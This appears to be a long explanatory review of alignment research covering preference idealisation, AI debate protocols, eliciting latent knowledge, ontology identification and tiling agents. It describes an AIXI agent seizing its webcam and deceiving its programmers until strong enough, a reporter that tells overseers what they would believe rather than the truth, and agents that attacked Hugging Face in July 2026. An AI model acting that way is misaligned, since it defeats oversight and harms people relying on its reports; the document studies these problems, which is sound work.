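Stuart Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function* (2019) proposes a method that does not require long reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that observing behaviour is not enough to separate a person's goals from her mistakes, so Armstrong uses her mental models, in which people constantly make small comparisons. For example, someone imagines walking home in the rain or taking the bus, and prefers the bus with everything else held equal. Armstrong calls these partial preferences. The system would collect them, ask the person brief hypothetical questions about cases she has not considered, and combine everything into one utility function. Stronger preferences would get more weight, and her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less jealous, would adjust the weights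 of the others.

Armstrong aims for an adequate function and does not claim that a uniquely correct one exists. His plan depends on finding mental models in a real brain and working out what their parts refer to, which nobody knows how to do in general. The designers must also choose many of the rules for weighing one preference against another.

| Proposal | What it idealises | What the system estimates | Whose judgement counts | Main undefined step |
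|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, thought, character and shared upbringing | Where people's wishes would agree | Everyone now alive | How to extrapolate minds and combine the results |
| Christiano's formalisation | Time and computing power | The values one person would settle on | The recorded person | How to ensure that the model is of her and that she stays sane |
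| QACI | The chance to answer many hypothetical questions | The score she would give each action | Whoever answers the file | What a good answer contains, and how to combine hypotheses |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Consistency | A utility function that fits her present preferences | The person as she is | How to read preferences from a brain and weigh them |

### When the order of reflection changes the answer

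Suppose Ruth is deciding what kind of future she wants, and finds each of these judgements plausible:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, without harming anybody else, does not make a world worse.
- Of two worlds with equally many people, the one with more happiness and more equality is better.
- A vast population whose lives are barely worth living is worse than a smaller, very happy one.

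The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that these judgements conflict. We can start with the small, happy world, add people with poor lives, and then make everyone equally well off at a slightly higher average. Repeating these steps leads to the vast population, though no step seems to make things worse. Ruth might keep the judgements she has already accepted and reject any new one that contradicts them. She will then favour the vast population if she considers it last, but reject one of the other judgements if she starts by condemning it. She makes no factual mistake either way. Perhaps much longer reflection would lead her to the same view from either starting point, but nothing guarantees it.

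Coherent extrapolated volition treats her case as "spread". Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has yet to make, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave the options open and wait. That seems sensible, though the more such decisions there are, the less the machine will do. The same difficulty affects the procedure itself. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting procedures might rewrite themselves into different final ones, each the best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. But judging whether they have requires a standard of niceness that doesn't come from the endpoint they reached.

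Christiano's proposal and QACI always return a definite answer, because the person's situation determines the order in which she thinks about things. But that answer could be arbitrary if rearranging her notes would have changed it. A careful person might notice this, consult copies of herself who met the arguments in other orders, and rely only on what they agreed about, but the designers would be depending on her to think of doing so.

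Armstrong's method takes all three of Ruth's judgements as she holds them today, so the result depends on the weights rather than the order. A modest increase in the weight on equality could change the result from the small population to the vast one, and Ruth has probably never had an opinion about what that weight should be.

### When idealised people still disagree

In a group of a hundred people, the percentages in Yudkowsky's example would mean that sixty favour some change and ten oppose it. If the sixty each favour it with a strength of 1, and the machine halves their total because their view is muddled, they count for 30. If the ten each oppose it with a strength of 4 and no muddle, they count for 40, and the change does not happen. If their strength were 2, they would count for only 20 and lose. The outcome depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, and the 2004 essay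 has no scale for this. Its preference for "no" over "yes" helps when the danger is that the machine will do something drastic. It helps much less when one group wants a cure for ageing and another regards the cure as an abomination, because people then die if the machine does nothing.

Yudkowsky argues for including everybody all the same. He imagines terrorists who are clever and cautious enough to build a superintelligence, and who fear that they are mistaken about something fundamental. They ask what they would advise an atheist in their position to do. He would not listen if they told him to extrapolate only believers, so they advise him to extrapolate the whole world, and then follow that advice themselves. This is a good reason for people who distrust each other to accept the procedure. But the terrorists accept it partly because they expect a wiser humanity to share their faith, while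 the atheist presumably expects the opposite, so at least one side will be disappointed by the outcome.

When only one person's judgement counts, the AI doesn't have to resolve disagreements between people. That person can choose to consult others or set up a simulated parliament. If she wanted as many diamonds as possible, an AI using QACI would pursue that goal.

### When someone manipulates the adviser

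One obvious way for the simulated person to use her powerful computer is to search possible futures for the best one. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes possible worlds that are dreadful but pass every test people would think of applying to them. Even if nobody designed such a world, an unconstrained search through all possible futures, like the one in Christiano's proposal, would eventually find one, and anyone who inspected it would be drawn to it.

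Her approval is a proxy goal, and a search for the futures she rates highest can find ones that win her approval without being good. Suppose the best of the good futures scores 95 with her, and one future in a billion is a siren world that scores 100. If she looks at ten futures chosen at random, her chance of seeing a siren world is one in a hundred million. If her computer examines every future and shows her the one with the highest score, she is certain to see one. She would be safer with less computing power, but she was supposed to need that power to judge well. She could also search only for arguments rather than worlds, or have several copies of herself check one another, but she or the designers must think of these precautions before anything has gone wrong.

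The system itself might influence her. If she studies the system that will act on her answer, her answer will depend partly on how it behaves, which gives it a reason to behave in whatever way leads her to choose an easy goal. Leaving any model of the system out of her deliberation prevents this, but she may then find it hard to give the system good advice.

Outsiders also threaten QACI, because its search for the file could find a forgery. Leake and Persson add several defences. The search gives priority to the closest match in time, which is meant to stop an attacker from capturing it by creating copies of the file. A genuine answer must carry a signature, a long string that takes a lot of computation to produce from the answer and the question together. The system also gets large records of its surroundings from before and after the file's creation, and must find all of them in the right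 order. These measures protect the link between the person and the system, but they don't protect her from an argument she thinks up herself.

Yudkowsky considers a final check, in which a "Last Judge" looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no, but he is wary of it because the judge could veto real moral progress. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned ending slavery if it led there. A judge from today could make the same kind of mistake. The judge would also approve a siren world, which is a bad outcome that looks good.

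### Norms that people could agree to

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that preferences, idealised or not, are the right target. They argue that a list of preferences leaves out much of what people mean by a value such as kindness, and that some values cannot be put on a single scale. They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Dale and Saad raise a similar worry in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, pointing out that some people are sociopaths or sadists.

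Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. This approach is contractualist because it justifies rules by whether people could agree to live under them. For example, a system that prepares tax returns would follow the norms of an honest accountant. It would refuse to help with fraud even if the client still wanted to commit it after long reflection. It would not need a theory of what the client ultimately values.

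Negotiating standards of conduct deals with disagreement better than coherent extrapolated volition does. People with incompatible religions can agree on rules about lying, theft and traffic without agreeing on anything deeper. Negotiation is also much closer to how institutions already work. But someone has to decide who takes part and what happens when the negotiation fails. Future people and animals cannot take part, so their interests depend on what a fair negotiation would have concluded, which is again a judgement nobody has made. Negotiators can also set standards only for conduct they understand. The approach seems strongest where many systems have limited roles, and weakest for the original problem of a system whose work nobody can evaluate.

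### Judging an argument one branch at a time

Developers cannot train a system on any of these proposals, because nobody can look up the result of an idealised process and use it as a score. Christiano later worked on a definition that comes closer to being usable for training. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagines a person who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine perfectly imitates what she would do if she were asked, and the imitated person has such a machine as well. This creates an endless tree of people, each answering part of a question, and no one could ever inspect all of it. He called this setup his best precisely specified model of enlightened judgement, but said it was problematic.

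Debate can get some of the benefit by inspecting one branch. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose having two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that maintaining a lie is harder than refuting one.

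The main theoretical result in "AI Safety via Debate" concerns a judge who can do only a modest amount of work, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser gives this judge a proof to check, the judge can settle any question in the class NP. A solved sudoku is an example of such a proof, since it is hard to find but easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

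The reason resembles Shannon's account of chess. To prove that White can force a win, an adviser would have to show a reply to every move Black might make, and there are far too many to go through. But an opponent trying to refute the claim will pick the line most dangerous to White, so the judge needs to watch only that game.

Arguments can work in the same way. Suppose a claim rests on two smaller claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels, ending in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) basic claims. One debater defends the original claim. At each level, the opponent picks the smaller claim it says is false, and the debate continues with that one. The judge checks 20 times that the two smaller claims support the one above them, then checks one basic claim. If the original claim is false and every split is valid, at least one of the two smaller claims is false at each level, so an opponent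 who knows which one can always lead the judge to a false basic claim. If only one basic claim is false, a judge who checked one at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding it.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two debaters chose which six pixels to reveal, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

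### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 20-level example works only if the opponent "knows which half it is". In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how this can fail. A dishonest debater can hide a mistake in a long argument so that the honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know where the mistake is. If the honest debater guesses at every level, its chance of reaching a single false basic claim is again about one in a million.

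For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that one such 600-digit number is prime because neither half of the range of possible factors contains a number that divides it. The debaters could halve that range about a thousand times, which is manageable for a debate. The honest debater knows that one of the halves contains a factor, but finding out which may take longer than the age of the universe. A judge who trusts every argument in which nobody can point to a mistake will believe the lie, but distrusting all such arguments would also mean rejecting many long arguments that are correct.

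*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the opponent a different task. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones as before. Its opponent, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the mistake. The prover then has to argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the prime-number example, an estimator that knows the range contains one factor, but not where, can give each half a 50% chance of being free of factors. A prover that also does not know where the factor is cannot reliably show that 50% is wrong.

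They prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas in the earlier protocols it might have needed vastly more. The most important condition is stability, which means that the conclusion of an honest argument must not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims are slightly off. A case that averages a million independent pieces of evidence is stable, because an error of one in a million in each piece shifts the average by only one in a million. An argument that needs every one of 1,048,576 basic claims to be true is unstable, because even if each claim is independently 99.9999% likely, all of them are true only 35% of the time. An honest prover can't win with that argument even if its conclusion is correct, and has to find a more stable one.

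Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. A claim such as "this model will not sabotage its successor" may not have one, because a single overlooked exception could make it false. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the basic claims right. It concerns how well an honest strategy can do, and does not show that training would produce debaters that use it.

### Trials of debate

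Experiments have mostly tested simpler versions, in which the debaters have read a text and the judge has not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about stories. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging, since more persuasive debaters might have been better at deceiving them.

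In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had judges assess statements about COVID-19, a public controversy on which people hold stronger opinions than they do on short stories. Debate improved the judges' accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. Judges who already held mainstream views gained more than sceptical ones.

The benefit of debate is less clear when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic as well as on hidden texts. Debate beat a single adviser arguing a randomly assigned side on every kind of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the text was hidden, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. Those other tasks are closer to the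 intended use of debate, where the judge can see all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning. One quotation can often settle a debate about a hidden story, so success there is only weak evidence that debate would work for long arguments in which a flaw is hard to find.

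## Connecting a goal to things in the world

Whether designers learn a goal from people or define it by idealised judgement, the goal refers to things that the system has to find in its own model of the world. This step is hard to study with human values, because people disagree about what those values are. Researchers therefore often imagine a machine with the simpler goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

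Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes the problem of specifying a program that maximises the amount of diamond, given as much computing power as it needs. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms (atoms with six protons in the nucleus) bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the program maximises the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state. Arbital lists the problem as unsolved. Since the goal is so simple, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason that value specification is difficult.

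### Pictures of diamonds

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, which it receives as an input. A designer who wants diamonds could therefore give the agent a webcam and reward it for seeing them. But as *ontology identification*, a technical tutorial, points out, the agent could get more reward by seizing the webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing attempts to take control would only teach the agent to deceive and placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

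Scoring the world itself would be better, but AIXI's programs make this difficult. A program that predicts the webcam perfectly might contain a model of every atom in the room. The designer knows that the program's output predicts the webcam's signal, but has no general rule for finding which other parts of the program represent the diamonds.

An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world includes, such as atoms or trees. Ontology identification means finding the parts of a system's model that represent the things a goal refers to.

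### When the physics changes

Designers can avoid the problem by choosing the ontology in advance. Suppose designers who know only the physics of 1900 build a machine that can model only universes made of classical atoms. Its model labels each carbon atom with the number 6 and lists the atoms bonded to it. The utility function then only needs to count the atoms labeled 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms labeled 6.

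*Ontology identification* describes what this machine would do if experiments revealed nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons. The machine can't draw this conclusion, because none of the universes it can represent contains nuclei. Its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The machine would then try to make diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Diamond in our world would not count toward its goal, and its behavior here would be hard to predict.

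*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives a similar example, in which an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc suggests translating the goal with a map φ, which assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. A second map goes the other way. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by probability.

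De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first models the corridor as four squares, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched each end with the same end in the old model and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope. But if the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same mapping would have given the new middle square a utility of about 0.5, and it isn't clear that this square should be worth anything. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

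Any translation of a goal into a new model also settles cases that the original goal left open. A carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital's definition counts it as carbon, but a designer who had never heard of neutrons would not have specified whether it counts. *Ontology identification* compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make up a person. The machine could ask its programmers, but it would first need to identify them in its new model.

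A system could run into this problem long before it discovered new physics. A practical system would model an aeroplane's wings as shapes rather than collections of atoms, and it would keep looking for more efficient ways to represent things. Each improvement could remove the part of the model that the system's goal depended on.

### Values that depend on a person's own model

The diamond example assumes that the designers can say what they are referring to. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people often can't. A latent variable is something that a model infers instead of observing directly. A tree is one, since we infer that it is there from the light that reaches our eyes. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, and they care about what those variables actually are, not their own estimates of them. For example, people want others to be happy, not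 just to look happy.

Suppose an AI system tries to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. She won't notice it unless the pictures show it, perhaps in a news report. If she ranks the worlds with such reports low but misses the genocides in the others, the system may learn that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

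It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects using a model of the world that may not be able to represent them. A premodern thinker, for example, could hardly have judged a plan involving genetic engineering. Observing her behaviour would not be enough either, even if she made no mistakes, because she may care about people her actions will never affect, and none of her choices can reveal that.

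A system that uses a person's model of the world may predict badly, but the things that person values may not be defined in the system's own model. Wanting ghosts to be happy is an extreme case, because that wish probably doesn't refer to anything in the world. Wentworth is more optimistic about concepts like "tree". Trees form a repeating pattern, so examining one gives information about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this.

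### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, studies the problem for trained networks. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for plans that lead to such videos. Some plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

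To predict that picture correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere. Developers could add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

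| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | It is gone | It is there |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters answer those correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the honest one. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

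Developers could add harder examples by having someone stage a hidden theft and label it truthfully. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could also imitate a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would get the staged thefts right and fail only when the system used a trick no human could understand, which is when people would most need an honest answer.

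Developers could also choose between reporters by how they work. Suppose the predictor calculates events in order. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator needs the rest of the video, because something later, such as a tear in the fake picture, might reveal the theft. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for each additional part of the predictor's calculation it uses, and for the calculation it does itself.

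In the counterexample, a more careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. An honest reporter has to keep reading the predictor's calculation to find out whether he does, while a dishonest one can stop and answer that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds either that this is true or that people will believe it. The dishonest reporter uses less of the calculation, so the penalty favours it.

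Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They do this because a method that works on systems at about human level might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Their counterexamples therefore show that nobody has a good argument that ordinary training wouldn't produce a human simulator, not that it would produce one.

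ARC then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in awards, including 24 honourable mentions. In one winning proposal, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but then says that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt was almost the same as the ninth. Developers might therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

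But the predictor might describe the world in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then also change sharply. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, and it found new counterexamples to the main types of proposal. It has since turned to predicting a network's behaviour from its structure.

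### When two models must share a concept

ARC's cases leave open whether the predictor has anything that corresponds to a human concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions it must. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

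- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The translation theorem assumes that Alice's variable and Bob's variable both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then work out the value of Alice's.

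Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, and Λ is the coin's probability of landing heads (its bias). Once the bias is known, one batch gives no further information about the other, so mediation holds. Either batch is enough to estimate the bias of a roughly fair coin to within about 1.6 percentage points, so redundancy holds approximately. Bob may never have thought about bias, and his latent variable might be the complete record of the first batch. This also satisfies mediation, since the second batch can't add anything to what is already known about the first. Bob can still get a good estimate of Alice's variable, the bias, by counting the heads in his record.

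If Alice's variable were the bias together with the result of the first flip, it would still satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because the second batch doesn't reveal that flip. If Bob's variable were the record of the second batch, he could estimate the bias but could not recover the first flip. The proof that redundancy is necessary uses the same idea. Bob can choose either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each.

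Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In a worked example, they ask whether most tosses in one batch landed heads, when every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start. Knowing the other batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

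Temperature is another likely natural latent. Any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the other details of one portion are almost no help in predicting a distant one. This offers some hope for de Blanc's agent, because if its old physics correctly predicted two portions of the gas, any new physics that fully explains how they are related must contain enough information to recover the temperature.

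### Values without this guarantee

Some of the values discussed in *The Pointers Problem* may not meet the redundancy condition. A miserable person can smile and sound cheerful, so neither her smile nor her voice is enough to determine whether she is happy. The happiness of people we will never meet may leave no trace in anything that both the human and the machine predict, and nothing observable determines whether ghosts are happy.

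The diamond's safety also fails the condition if one of the two observables is the camera's picture, because a skilled theft leaves the picture unchanged. Other observables might work, such as the weight on the pedestal and the light passing through the stone, but they would have to be the same for people and the predictor.

A concept that fails the conditions may still be translatable. The theorem covers every variable that Bob could use, but a particular machine trained on human writing might well have the human concept. Designers would need some other reason to believe that it did.

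Even for concepts that meet the conditions, the theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, but people often build a machine because it predicts better than they do. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Developers who trained a reporter to find the translation could still end up with a human simulator.

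The approximate version has a further weakness if a system optimises hard for the translated goal. Its error is averaged over the situations that the agents expect, so an unpredictable failure in one situation in a million adds only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty. But a system that searches for the highest-scoring situations may find one where the translation fails, just as an unrestricted search through possible futures can find the rare future that only looks good.

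### Whether trained networks share human concepts

Trained networks seem to share many concepts with people and with one another. Wentworth and Lorell cite findings of apparently human concepts inside language models. They also note that developers can often merge separate networks, and that a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that different networks largely converge on common internal representations. They conclude that convergence is largely the default.

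They also give a reason, though not a proof, to expect a network's model to contain natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for how two observables are related, so a system with limited room for information will tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either observable alone, so it suits a system that must keep working when one input is unreliable. This reasoning doesn't establish how much of the model would take this form.

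The question matters to mainstream developers as well as theorists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) examines the standard approach to alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model's outputs through training. It roughly estimates that more than 500 people work on this approach. It says one assumption the approach depends on is that models learn "a fundamentally humanish ontology".

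The evidence for convergence comes from networks that learned largely from human data and that people can still partly understand. Christiano and colleagues were more worried about messy mismatches, in which parts of a model's reasoning correspond to no concept people would recognise, and they thought that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. A language model's fluent use of the word "diamond" is not enough to tell the two reporters apart, because both would use the word fluently. Researchers need cases where the model has information that people lack, and a way to check its answer that doesn't depend on what people believe.

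## Agents that reliably pursue the goal they are given

A system could have the right goal and know which parts of its model the goal refers to, but still pursue it badly. Theorists often start from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations, and ask what would have to change for such an agent to exist in the world.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and work out what any sequence of button presses would do in each. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI has the same advantages. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI, so it never appears in a world it reasons about.

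An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and is smaller than that world. It cannot store a complete model of the world, because that model would have to include a complete model of the agent. It also cannot foresee all the consequences of what it knows, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Because it is made of ordinary parts, it can rebuild itself or build a successor, so it needs some way to judge whether the result will still pursue the goal.

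### Why an agent cannot prove that its successor is safe

Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. This looks like an easy case, since the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent that creates successors like itself in this way a tiling agent, as if it were repeating a pattern across a floor. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described why the agent cannot approve the successor:

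1. The agent must prove in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot check the successor's actions one at a time, because the successor is supposed to handle situations that the agent cannot foresee. It knows only that the successor will take an action *b* if T proves "*b* is safe", and not otherwise.
3. It therefore has to prove, for every action *b* open to the successor, that if T proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
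4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □X means that T proves X.
5. Let P be "*b* is safe". If the agent completes the third step, T proves that every available action is safe, including releasing a poison.

So either the successor has no dangerous options or T proves something false. An agent therefore cannot complete the third step if its axioms are sound and its successor could do harm, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

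The theorem is surprising because "if T proves P, then P" looks like a harmless statement of confidence in T. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a simple calculation, so T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if it proves L, it proves P. If T also proves the statement of confidence, it can combine the two to prove that if it proves L, then P. This is L itself, so T proves L and therefore P.

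The agent could instead build a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, while somebody who builds an improved system wants the opposite. If an agent's axioms contain 100 layers of this kind of trust, its successor can have 99, and the line ends after 100 generations.

An agent could also trust its successor without proof, but this leads to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Demski and Garrabrant report that the methods that avoid both problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers,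 which accept any result above a threshold.

### When the agent's choice is one of the facts

Löb's theorem can also make a single decision go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, with the goal of getting as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

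Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5.

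The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 gives that action a probability of zero, so it has to divide zero by zero to work out what would happen if it took the $10. Occasional random actions would give the agent real evidence about each option, but the evidence can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not predict it, so the applicant might learn that stealing is profitable, even though an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

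The interviewer is a problem because the world contains something that tracks how the agent decides. The clearest case is an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself. Each can cooperate or defect, and neither can see what the other does:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are the agent's payoffs. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes. Its action cannot affect the copy, and defecting gets it 1 more whatever the copy does, so it defects. The copy runs the same program on the same inputs, so it defects too, and each gets 1. If the agent instead treats its decision as settling what the program does wherever it runs, the only possible results are 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

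The right choice against an imperfect copy is much less clear. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 4 − 3*p*, so cooperation is better if *p* is above 2/3. But this calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about the other player, and two players can make the same choice without running the same reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over a similar agent should fall sharply as the two become less alike, but they leave open how this would work.

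The question now arises in practice. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on the same model, so they were much more alike than any two human accomplices. If an agent joined because its peers were doing so, the behavior it was following partly reflected its own tendencies.

Decision theory also bears on whether an agent will keep the goal and the rules it started with. A designer who built an agent to follow causal decision theory could not count on it to keep doing so. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, such an agent can see that it would do better as a cooperator, if any change it made to itself would also appear in the copy. It has a similar reason to change in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. Before the prediction,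 the agent would want to change itself so that it leaves the $1,000, because after the prediction an agent that still follows causal decision theory takes both boxes.

### Recent work on tiling

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that weighs probabilities instead of demanding proofs might therefore be able to trust its successors, but Armstrong did not show that it would.

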